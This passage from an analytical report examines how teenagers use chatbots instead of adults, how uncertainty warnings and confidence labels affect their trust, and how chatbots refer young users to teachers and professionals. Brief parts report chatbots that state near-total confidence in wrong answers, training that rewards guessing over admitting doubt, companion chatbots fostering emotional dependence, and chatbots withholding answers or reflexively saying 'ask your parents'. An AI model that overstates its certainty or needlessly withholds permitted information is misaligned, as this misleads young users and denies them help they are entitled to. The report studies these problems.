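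Family difficulties also appear in other surveys. In the survey of 13- to 24-year-olds that MindSite News describes, the heaviest users included those who had been bullied, who felt put down by their parents or who had lived with violence at home. This is consistent with young people using chatbots because asking an adult is hard, but troubled young people may also have more to ask about.

### Does the chatbot replace the adult?

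A chatbot displaces a teacher or parent if a young person asks that adult less than they would have without it. Frequent chatbot use doesn't prove this. Suppose a student asks a teacher four questions a week, then starts asking a chatbot ten more while still asking the teacher four. The teacher's share of the questions drops from 100% to 29%, but the chatbot hasn't displaced the teacher. Without the chatbot, the student might have taken those ten questions to a search engine or never asked them.

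Studies give mixed evidence on whether students increasingly ask AI instead of people. Several of the undergraduates interviewed by Hou and colleagues had noticed classmates asking each other less. One, who had returned to university after two years away, described a "culture shock". These accounts relied on memory and were mostly about asking other students, not teachers. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues found that university students in spring 2025 ranked AI as a source of help about where another group had ranked it a year earlier, after a rise during 2023–24, so its growth may have levelled off.

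In the Rithm Project's survey, 53% of young people said they used AI for emotional support alongside people rather than instead of them. The researchers called one group of those who used it for personal support "private processors". Freeland Fisher reports in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data* that only 7% of this group always had someone to turn to offline. Without a chatbot, many of them might have kept their problems to themselves. But the survey can't rule out that they had drifted away from people because the chatbot was easier.

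To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same young people for a year or more and record how many questions they asked each source, by subject. If a student asked adults fewer questions after starting to use a chatbot more, that would suggest displacement. The drop would have to be larger than usual, since parents' standing as a source of knowledge declined between the ages of 9 and 18 long before chatbots. Researchers would also have to check whether the drop came first, as it would if a student turned to a chatbot after a quarrel with a teacher. Giving randomly chosen schools a chatbot a year before others would provide more convincing evidence.

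Neither Hou and colleagues nor the Dutch researchers followed the same students over time, and The Rithm Project's *What Don't We Know* calls its survey a snapshot that does not establish lasting effects. Piombo and colleagues mention longitudinal research on young people in Asia, but the result they cite links reasons for using AI to later adjustment and does not show whether young people ask adults less.

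Using a chatbot could also lead students to ask adults more questions. A student who is too embarrassed to tell the teacher "I don't understand acceleration" might work through the lesson with a chatbot and arrive at a question that is easier to ask and to answer, such as "Does the car on the bend count, since its direction changes?" Gray and Hobbs built a chatbot called Beacon that answered only from a university's approved programming materials. Students valued it as a first step before going to a lecturer, though they were cautious about trusting its answers without checking. Gray and Hobbs evaluated their own system through questionnaires and interviews, which showed how students viewed it but not whether more of them went on to see a lecturer. Some of the young people Hopelab interviewed had also used chatbots to work out what to say to other people, for example in an email to a grieving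 friend.

Whether a student who asks a chatbot goes on to ask a teacher probably depends on whether the chatbot's answer satisfies them. If its explanation of the bend seems good enough, the student has no reason to raise the matter in class, and the teacher doesn't learn that the lesson confused students or, in this case, that it was wrong.

### Less trust, the same reliance

If students use chatbots because asking people is a burden, making them trust chatbots less may not change whom they ask. In the example at the start, a warning that lowers the student's trust in the chatbot from 80% to 70% reduces the value of asking it from 8 points to 7, which is still more than the teacher's 6.5. An anonymous question box that reduces the burden of asking the teacher from 3 points to 1 raises the value of asking the teacher to 8.5, so the student asks the teacher with no change in trust. Pal and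 colleagues draw a similar conclusion and propose that chatbots help students take their questions to people.

Bad experiences don't seem to drive many students away either. Of the 15 students interviewed in Shanghai, 14 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but most of them rarely gave up on chatbots. A student who keeps asking may still accept fewer answers, so a warning could reduce deference without reducing use. But as the Estonian experiment suggested, a warier student may also reject many correct answers.

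Distrust does keep some young people away from AI. In the Rithm Project's survey, 28% rarely or never used it. Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes 55% of this group as "conscious abstainers", who tended to distrust AI or consider it harmful. They made up about 15% of everyone surveyed. Some of them could have avoided AI because they objected to its harms, even if they thought its answers were accurate.

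Trust should also matter more when a wrong answer can do harm. Suppose a teenager has an embarrassing question about the dose of a medicine. A right answer is again worth 10 points, but a wrong one loses 30, and the embarrassment of asking a doctor takes away 7. If the teenager expects the doctor to be right 95% of the time and the chatbot 80%, asking the doctor is worth 1 point and asking the chatbot 2. If the same warning that made no difference to the homework cuts trust in the chatbot to 70%, asking it is worth −2, and the teenager asks the doctor instead.

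## Telling young users that an answer may be wrong

A warning that lowers a teenager's trust in a chatbot overall lowers it for right answers as well as wrong ones. Ideally, the warning would appear beside a wrong dose of medicine but not beside a right one. Some kinds of uncertainty signal can come closer to this than others, but only if they tend to express more doubt about wrong answers than about right ones.

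### Kinds of uncertainty signal

The examples in this table are for the student with the homework question about the car on the bend.

| Signal | What the student might see | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes", under every reply | The company writes it once |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure how your course defines it, but yes" | The model writes it as part of the answer |
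| Confidence number or label | "85% confident" or "high confidence" | The system asks the model for a figure or calculates one |
| Highlighted passage | Colour behind the sentence about Friday's test | The system scores each word or claim and marks the doubtful ones |
| Automatic second check | "A second check disagreed with this answer" | Another model, or a search of sources, examines the answer |

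A standing disclaimer appears unchanged with every answer. The other signals can vary with the answer, but if a chatbot hedges every reply, its hedging is also a standing disclaimer.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, describe several ways to get a confidence number. The simplest is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any chatbot, but the number is just more generated text and may be as unreliable as the answer. Another way is to use the probabilities with which the model chose each word, which companies often don't reveal. Or the system can put the same question to the model ten times and count the replies, so that eight replies of "yes" give a confidence of 80%. That takes about ten times the computing, and a model that has picked up a common textbook mistake may repeat it all ten times.

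Automatic second checks have a similar weakness, because a second copy of a model may approve the first copy's mistake. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt open mathematical problems and a separate copy check each claimed solution. They also had the proofs checked by software that verifies every logical step, but no such software exists for most homework.

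Pattern Playground, an online reference for interface designers, recommends showing a model's confidence as a rough category or range unless an exact number is known to match the model's accuracy. A label such as "80% confident" looks like a measurement even if nobody has tested whether such answers are right 80% of the time.

### What a blanket warning costs

Suppose a chatbot gives a student 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the student accepts 85% of both the right and the wrong ones. A blanket warning makes the student warier of every answer, and acceptance of both kinds falls to 70%. A selective warning flags only 15 answers, 6 of them wrong. The student accepts 40% of the flagged answers and still accepts 85% of the others. These figures are invented, and the acceptance rates are averages.

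| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76.5 | 8.5 | 0 points |
| Blanket warning | 63 | 7 | 0 points |
| Selective warning | about 72.5 | 5.8 | 22.5 points |

With the blanket warning, the student avoids 1.5 wrong answers but loses 13.5 right ones, or nine right answers for every wrong one avoided. A sterner warning that cut acceptance to 50% would leave that ratio unchanged, because the student would avoid 3.5 wrong answers and lose 31.5 right ones. With the selective warning, the student avoids 2.7 wrong answers and loses about 4 right ones, a ratio of 1.5 to one.

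The value of either warning depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the medicine example, a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 30. If a rejected answer scores zero, the blanket warning saves 45 points on rejected wrong answers but loses 135 on rejected right ones, while the selective warning saves 81 and loses about 40.

A student who looks up the answers they reject spends extra time but does not lose the right ones. At five minutes per check, avoiding one error takes 12.5 minutes with the selective warning and 50 minutes with the blanket one.

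Selective warnings become harder to target accurately as chatbots improve. The signal in this example flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, a signal with the same rates would flag more than 16 right answers for every wrong one. It would need to raise far fewer false alarms to stay useful.

### Whether a model's doubt tracks its errors

A model's stated confidence can be too high overall and still be useful for flagging answers that may be wrong. If its stated confidence is 99% for most of its right answers and 95% for most of its wrong ones, the model is badly overconfident, but a system could flag every answer below 97%. A model whose stated confidence is always 80%, and which is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

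Khaitan and colleagues found the first pattern in ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They had it pick open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each one. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved 10%. Still, in a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. The invented selective warning would score 75% on the same measure. However, the model solved only nine problems, and predicting success on unsolved mathematics is very different from judging whether a homework answer may be wrong.

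ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would be expected to score 0.1875.

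Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst (0.367), although it was one of the newer models tested. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, so a teenager's protection may depend on which version of a chatbot they use.

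Some models' confidence is no use for flagging answers that may be wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence was about 99% whether its answer was right or wrong, and 68% of its factual answers were both confident and wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of judging which answer a 17-year-old had written. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. With those five, a system that flagged low-confidence answers would flag wrong answers no more often than right ones, or less often.

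Models may contain better information about their errors than their stated confidence suggests. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found signals inside models that matched their accuracy well but were almost unrelated to their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that word probabilities separate small models' right and wrong answers much better than the confidence the models state when asked. Training can reduce this mismatch. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence accurately gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors, and its reasoning did not become less accurate.

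The usual training does little to reward models for expressing doubt. *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an opinion article (Wineburg and Ziv, 2025), describes OpenAI research on this problem. If "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting doubt. If a wrong answer instead lost as many points as a right one gained, guessing would score better on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

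The independent tester Artificial Analysis uses that kind of scoring in a test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly among all those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. On nearly all the questions it didn't get right, it declined to answer or gave a partial answer. So the best current models can often avoid stating a falsehood when they lack the facts. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the number of right answers matters too. The test also covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, and doesn't include questions about a particular teacher's lesson plans.

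### A popup in a Tokyo classroom

The most direct evidence on warning adolescents comes from *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026). The experiment took place in autumn 2025 with 252 seventh-graders, aged 12 and 13, at a secondary school in Tokyo. The students practised solving pairs of equations on a computer tutor, guided by a cartoon fox called Maddox, for about 30 minutes in total over two lessons.

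A popup appeared each of the three times the tutor, Maddox, introduced a new method. Some students, chosen at random within each class, saw a warning that "Maddox can make mistakes" and a reminder to read his messages thoughtfully and think critically. The others saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Because both groups were reminded to pay attention, the comparison mainly tests the effect of mentioning mistakes. Maddox made no mistakes, and the researchers had written all his hints and feedback in advance, without using a language model.

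| Average for each problem-solving step | Warned of mistakes | Told to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 |

The warned students asked for about 45% more hints, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The differences in error rate and time were not significant. Because the researchers tested three outcomes, some statisticians would apply a stricter threshold, which the result for hints would narrowly miss. Another school should therefore repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect.

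The extra hints came from Maddox, the source the popup had warned about, so the result doesn't show that warned students turn to teachers, parents or classmates. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have doubted a hint and asked for more to clarify it, or become less sure of their own work. They also mention *help abuse*, in which students click through hints without thinking about them. We can't tell from the hint count alone which of these explanations is right.

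The experiment also can't show whether the warning helped students catch errors, because there were none. The warning's effect on how much students learned is unknown, too. Cancelled classes kept many of the warned students from taking the final test, and the researchers didn't report the scores.

### Hedges

Testing a chatbot that makes errors can show more about how well learners tell right answers from wrong ones. In a 2026 experiment on science and maths learning, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. The researchers concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible, and that learners needed help to stay engaged when they stopped using the chatbot. The participants were probably adults, since *Towards the effective and responsible use of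 imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) describes the wider research as a study of adult learners.

In the same experiment, shorter chatbot answers made it easier for learners to detect logical errors. Shortening an answer doesn't require the chatbot to estimate its confidence. A 14-year-old may be more likely to notice a gap in a three-sentence explanation of acceleration than in a three-paragraph one.

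*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the effect of hedges depended heavily on their wording. In September 2023, adults answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with the help of an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI didn't hedge, they agreed with 81% of its answers and got 64% of the questions right. When half of its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", they agreed with 75% and got 73% right. An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but it seems") had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant.

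The researchers placed these hedges at random, so the hedges didn't show where the errors were. Participants probably did better because the hedges made them warier and led some to search for answers themselves. This added caution works well with an AI that is wrong half the time, but much less well with one that is wrong one time in ten.

People may not treat mild hedges as warnings. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's", the same rate as after the neutral phrase "I would answer it's". A designer who wants a student to check an answer would therefore do better with "I'm not sure" than with "I'm fairly sure".

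### Confidence labels and highlights

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, the dose of a blood-pressure medicine or the acceleration of a block. In the wrong answer about the block, the chatbot multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it, and got 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned at random.

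On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when its label showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. Both effects were small, and the randomly assigned label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the kind of label made no difference to their trust, but trust fell further when a wrong answer had been labeled high-confidence.

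Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, including three aged 16 or 17. One 17-year-old thought a confidence label would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". But he took 100% confidence to mean that the answer matched its source exactly, and an answer can match its source and still be wrong. He said he would "be very mad" and probably stop using AI if the chatbot were confident and wrong.

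A 23-year-old interviewee took a high confidence score to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Confidence labels should help users decide which answers to check, but they give a user like her a reason not to check any answer with a high score.

Highlighting uncertain passages at least shows the user where to look. In the physics homework, it could mark the claim about what Friday's test will include and leave the explanation of acceleration unmarked. Pattern Playground describes a large experiment on AI search by Li and Aral, in which highlighting lowered people's trust in wrong answers. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more right answers, so it may have worked partly as a general warning.

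*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking single words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marking relationships between parts of an answer as uncertain made people click fewer links and search the web less. Participants seem to have relied on the marks instead of checking other sources. None of these highlighting studies appears to have tested teenagers.

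### How adolescents respond to someone else's confidence

Hofmans and van den Bos (2025), in *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, give some reason to doubt that teenagers react to confidence labels as adults do. They compared 64 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with 68 adults aged 22 to 45. Participants saw either 5 or 45 red and blue mushrooms and estimated what percentage of a whole forest's mushrooms were blue. They then learned how confident a peer was (low, medium or high), saw the peer's estimate and could revise their own.

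Adolescents and adults both gave more weight to a peer's estimate when the peer was confident, or when they themselves had seen only five mushrooms. But the number of mushrooms they had seen made less difference to the adolescents, who moved less towards the peer's estimate than the adults did after seeing only five. In practice rounds, the adolescents also felt surer than the adults after seeing five mushrooms (1.99 against 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 3), though not after seeing 45. Their estimates were no more accurate than the adults'.

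The evidence that adolescents respond less to a peer's confidence is weaker. The age groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved their estimates as the peer's confidence rose. A difference appeared only in a mathematical model fitted to participants' choices. According to the model, adults treated each step up in a peer's confidence as if the peer had seen 89 more mushrooms, while adolescents treated it as if the peer had seen 62 more.

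If teenagers respond to chatbots in the same way, changing a label from "high confidence" to "low confidence" may affect them less than it affects adults. They may also be slower to notice that they know too little to judge the answer. But the experiment used a peer's guesses about mushrooms, not a chatbot's answers. The younger students in the trustworthy-chatbot workshops liked their chatbots to sound sure, so age may affect how people react to a confident-sounding chatbot in ways this experiment couldn't detect.

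### The case for warnings, and the objections

The main argument for warning young users is that they have few other clues to a chatbot's errors. Learners in the earlier statistics experiment reported few of the errors they saw. Wineburg and Ziv also argue that saying "I don't know" is essential to learning, and that a chatbot trained to avoid the phrase sets a bad example for students. A warning is also easy to add. In Tokyo, one sentence in a popup changed how 12- and 13-year-olds worked without clearly slowing them down.

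One objection is *habituation*. Pattern Playground argues that people soon stop reading a mark that never varies, and that a standing disclaimer shifts liability to users without telling them what to check. The evidence on such disclaimers is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective, while *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". Moving a disclaimer may not make it more effective, since *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of position in an exploratory survey of 52 people, most commonly aged 18 to 34.

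Habituation is a good argument against warning about every answer, but a weaker one against warning about a few. The selective warning in the example appears on 15 answers in 100, so it still stands out. The Tokyo experiment can't show how long even an occasional warning would keep working, because students saw the popup only three times. A school would need to follow students for at least a term to find out.

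Warnings may also reduce how much students learn. A student who rejects the chatbot's correct explanation of the bend may be left with the teacher's mistake, and the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses accepted fewer of its correct answers. Li and colleagues' mixed results suggest that constant hedging can have a similar effect. But a student who responds to a warning by working through the problem may learn more than one who copies a correct answer. Students are more likely to work through it if the warning gives them a specific task. A 14-year-old can act on "Check whether your course counts a change of direction" more easily than on "I may be wrong", which doesn't indicate where the error might be.

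The objection that warnings give false reassurance applies mainly when only some answers carry them. Students who are used to seeing warnings may assume that an answer without one has been checked, like the 23-year-old who thought a confident chatbot had already done the checking. The errors without warnings will tend to be those the model is most confident about. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six AI companies and found a substantial number of confident errors.

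If flags made the student in the example accept 95% of unflagged answers instead of 85%, the student would accept 6.2 wrong answers, which is more than the 5.8 in the original example but fewer than the 8.5 without any warning. The student would also accept about 80.5 right answers, four more than without a warning. So a signal that catches six errors in ten can still help even if it makes students trust unflagged answers more. A signal that is no better than chance, like the confidence of the model that runs on users' devices, would not help in this case. If it flagged 15 answers at random, it would catch an average of 1.5 errors, and the student would accept about 8.7 wrong answers, slightly more than with no warning.

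## Referring young users to teachers, parents and professionals

A student who doubts a chatbot's answer still has to find a better one. If the question is about Friday's test, that means asking the teacher. A chatbot can refer the student to the teacher, but the referral works only if the student then asks, and researchers have barely begun to measure how often students do.

### The parts of a referral

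The easiest way to trigger referrals is with a list of sensitive topics, but such a list is a crude guide to who needs help. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, note that a safety test for children might flag the question "What happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party?" A 15-year-old who is about to go to a party has good reason to ask this.

Signs of danger are a better trigger for referral, if the chatbot can recognise them. The chatbot could also refer users when it is unsure of its answer, but this wouldn't catch the errors it makes confidently, and a question that is hard for the chatbot may be hard for the teacher too. Pal and colleagues suggest that after several questions on the same concept, the chatbot could encourage the student to see a teaching assistant. However, a student who asks about acceleration five times may be stuck or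 simply interested.

A chatbot also has to specify whom to contact, because if it always recommends "a trusted adult", the child has to work out who is suited to the problem. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) describes how trained volunteers at krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people under 25, make that choice. For a minor conflict, they suggest an adult the young person already trusts. If the authorities may eventually have to step in, they start with a professional such as a school psychologist. They recommend specialist services for problems such as eating disorders, and the youth welfare office when a child is clearly in danger.

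Two choices remain: whether the chatbot still answers the question, and whether it helps the student start the conversation with the adult.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose the student asks the chatbot whether the car on the bend is accelerating, and mentions that the teacher said no.

| Reply | What the student might read | What the student has that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | "Yes. Its direction is changing, so it is accelerating." | An explanation, but no idea how the teacher will mark it |
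| Answer plus referral | The same answer, then "Ask your teacher how your course treats this." | An explanation and someone to ask |
| Referral in place of an answer | "That's a good question for your physics teacher." | Nothing to write down |
| Answer plus drafted question | The same answer, then "You could ask: 'Does a car on a bend count, since its direction changes?'" | An explanation and words to use in class |

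The drafted question also gives the teacher a chance to notice the mistake. Pal and colleagues also suggest that, for students afraid of looking stupid, a chatbot could mention how common the confusion is or turn the question into a post for a class forum.

When a chatbot writes a draft for a student, the student misses some learning, because working out what you don't understand is part of learning. The chatbot could reduce this loss by asking the student to try a first version. Pal and colleagues also suggest leaving deliberate gaps in an explanation for a classmate or teaching assistant to fill. This is riskier, because a student with nobody to ask would be left with a worse explanation. They have not tested any of these ideas.

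Whether to withhold the answer depends largely on *uptake*, the share of young people who follow a referral. In the earlier example of the question about Friday's test, which uses invented accuracies, the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the teacher 95%. If half the students ask the teacher and accept the reply, 77.5% end up with the right answer when the chatbot gives both an answer and a referral. With the answer alone, 60% do, and with the referral alone, 47.5% do, because the students who never ask have no answer. The referral alone would beat the answer alone only if more than 63% of students asked. In the example of the car on the bend, where the chatbot is right more often than the teacher, the referral alone would do worse even if every student asked.

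However, students who are satisfied with a chatbot's answer have less reason to ask anyone else. If 80% of students would ask the teacher when the chatbot withheld its answer, but only 20% would when it gave one, then 76% would end up with the right answer when it withheld and 67% when it answered. Nobody knows how much answering reduces the share of students who ask.

The balance also changes when a wrong answer does harm. In the earlier medicine example, a right answer gained 10 points and a wrong one lost 30, so a chatbot's answer does more good than harm only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Below that, even a teenager who will never ask a doctor is better off if the chatbot doesn't give a dose. It can still explain what the medicine is for and how to reach a pharmacist.

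### How often chatbots refer teenagers

Researchers have mostly tested how chatbots refer young users to help in emergencies, using simulated teenagers. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a researcher posed as three adolescents: one with suicidal thoughts, one who had experienced sexual assault and one who was using drugs or alcohol. Each persona talked to 25 popular chatbots, for a total of 75 conversations. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

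| Chatbots | Recognised the need for more urgent care | Referred the user to a specific resource |
|---|---|---|
| General assistants (30 conversations) | 90% | 73% |
| Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | 40% | 11% |
| All (75 conversations) | 60% | 36% |

The companion chatbots recognised an emergency in 18 conversations but gave a specific referral in only five. These results come from the first half of 2025, and the models have changed since.

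*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots, including several of the newest models, in 32,555 conversations. Twelve clinicians contributed to the scenarios and scoring criteria. One language model played teenagers aged 13 to 17, and another scored the chatbots' replies. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot had extra instructions, which included the user's age range and a direction to encourage support from trusted people and professionals.

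With the instructions, failures across all the safety criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Mock and colleagues don't give a simple referral rate. The closest criterion required chatbots to avoid encouraging emotional dependence on themselves and to help reduce it. Failures on that criterion fell from 54% to 15%, but most of the improvement was from failing to partly passing, and full passes rose only from about 4% to 18%.

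The instructions did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots missed in 52% of cases with or without them. The reasoning that nine of the models recorded before replying may help explain why. For 30% of the warning signs in teenagers' opening messages, the reasoning mentioned the detail without treating it as a safety concern. Telling a chatbot to refer users more often doesn't help if it fails to identify the risk. The companies' own apps may perform better or worse, since Mock and colleagues tested the models directly and could only approximate the companies' instructions for teenagers.

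Weaker signs of trouble can matter too. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues examined chatbots' replies to fictitious adolescents' questions about eating, weight and appearance. They thought chatbots could be a supportive source of information, but wanted them to direct more vulnerable users to help.

Even a prompt referral can fail if its details are wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate information about them.

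### Whether young people follow referrals

Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. They work for Crisis Text Line, a US service of the kind chatbots recommend, so they have both expertise and a stake in the question. Companies could count how many users click a link, but Zuromski and colleagues note that outside researchers have no access to those figures.

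Three studies address closely related questions. Baldofski and colleagues followed up krisenchat users whom human counsellors had referred. *Mixed-methods, cross-sectional assessment of a client-facing, family planning counseling chatbot* reports on a chatbot in Côte d'Ivoire that issued referrals users could redeem. In *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot*, Charles, Sauer and colleagues (2026) had students in Australia try a chatbot that offered links to support services for problems such as cyberbullying.

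| Study | Who received the referral | What counted as following it | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldofski and colleagues | People aged 12–25, average 17.3 | Saying four weeks later that they had contacted the person or service | 120 of 247 (49%) |
| Family-planning chatbot | Mostly people aged 19–24; 14% of users were under 19 | Redeeming the referral | 84 of 959 (9%) |
| Charles and colleagues | Students, average age 16.8 | Saying that a character they played had clicked a link | 141 of 224 (63%) |

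The Australian figure is the only one for a chatbot used mainly by teenagers, but it doesn't measure real uptake. The students were at school, acting out somebody else's problem, and clicking a link had no consequences for their character. When asked about their own worries, 39% said they were likely to seek help outside their family and friends, and 42% said they were unlikely to. Students who trusted the chatbot more were also more likely to report a click, but the researchers didn't vary trust, so trust may not have caused the clicks. Unlike ChatGPT, the chatbot selected its replies from a prewritten set.

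The krisenchat figure concerns real problems, but people rather than software made the referrals. Only about 13% of the users who had received a recommendation answered the follow-up survey, and they may have been the most willing ones. If none of the others acted on their recommendations, uptake was about 6%. The Ivorian figure doesn't depend on users' memories, though some women may have visited a clinic without redeeming the referral.

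Of the 127 krisenchat users who hadn't contacted the service they were referred to, 41% said they feared other people's reactions, 33% feared that their parents would find out and 25% feared being admitted to a psychiatric ward. Only two said the service was too far away or hard to reach, so a chatbot that added an address and opening hours would have helped very few of them. Explaining what a school psychologist keeps confidential might have helped more.

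Adults also seem reluctant to call crisis lines. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) reports on 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, more than half of whom had never tried a helpline. According to Zuromski and colleagues, none reported using a crisis line despite chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing. But many took other constructive steps, such as seeking support from people they knew, which a count of calls to the recommended number would miss.

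A helpful chatbot may reduce demand for human help. In a South African trial described in *Effects of digital chatbot on gender attitudes*, 8.4% of young women using one chatbot and 6.9% using another were interested in counselling, compared with more than 17% in the control conditions. The chatbots may have met some of the women's needs, or made counselling seem unnecessary to women who would have benefited from it.

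### What an adult can add

The best argument for referral is that an adult can know things the student didn't think to type. Cha and colleagues showed pairs of chatbot replies to 19 US social workers, therapists and others who work with young people. In one invented message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and one chatbot supplied them. The practitioners were alarmed because the danger lay in the relationship, which the child hadn't asked about. A teacher might notice such a danger from a change in the child's behaviour, even if the child asked nothing.

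Adults can also take practical action. A parent can lock away a medicine, drive to a hospital or sit with a frightened child all night, and a teacher can correct a lesson for the whole class. Adults also remain responsible afterwards. A school counsellor who gives bad advice has to face the student the following week, and may have to answer to an employer.

Adults can't help if they don't know there is a problem. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, found that only 16.4% of those who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had told a trusted adult, while 28% had told a friend. But some already had a professional to turn to. Among young people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked chatbots for such advice, compared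 with 19.2% of the whole sample. For them, a good referral might be as simple as "Mention this to your doctor next time".

### Unsafe homes, absent experts and mistaken adults

"Talk to your parents" is dangerous advice for some children. One practitioner criticised a chatbot for giving it to a child who didn't have enough to eat, because the parent might be spending the money on an addiction and take the question as an accusation. Another warned that telling parents about a pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities. One professional thought a reply that referred a child to their mother could be very dangerous, while another endorsed the same reply.

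A chatbot can't check whether a child's home is safe, but it can avoid assuming that it is. It could ask whether there is an adult the child would feel safe telling, and suggest several, such as an aunt, a school nurse or a helpline. One practitioner valued such a list because frightened children struggle to think of options. The list should be short and start with the person most able to help, since others doubted that younger children would read past the first paragraph. But a 13-year-old may choose the person who is harming them if that is the adult they trust, so the chatbot may also need to explain that some secrets are not theirs to keep.

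Other young people have no suitable adult within reach. A small town may have no specialist, and a school may have no physics teacher who studied physics. Of the 102 krisenchat users who gave details after making contact, 12 had found no appointment available. Practitioners wanted chatbots to suggest local services, but some worried about asking children where they live. One practitioner suggested that chatbots list what is available at each age instead of asking how old the user is. They could also list services by region. When a student needs homework help at eleven at night, the chatbot can answer immediately and save the question for a teacher in the morning.

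An adult can be available and kind but still wrong, like the teacher who forgot that direction counts. Safety experts are fallible too. Three clinicians independently rated each of 30 simulated conversations for Mock and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of the disagreement was about whether a given safety rule applied at all. A referral should therefore not present the adult's answer as final. The student can take the chatbot's reason to the teacher and ask for a response, which gives both of them a chance to find the error.

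### Privacy and too many referrals

Young people also have rights under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Children who can form their own views may express them on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity (article 12). Children may seek and receive information (article 13), and should have access to a range of sources, especially on well-being and health (article 17). They are also protected from arbitrary interference with their privacy (article 16). The convention binds governments, not chatbot companies, but it is useful for checking chatbot designs. For example, a chatbot that answers every question about contraception with "ask your parents" denies a 16-year-old both information and privacy.

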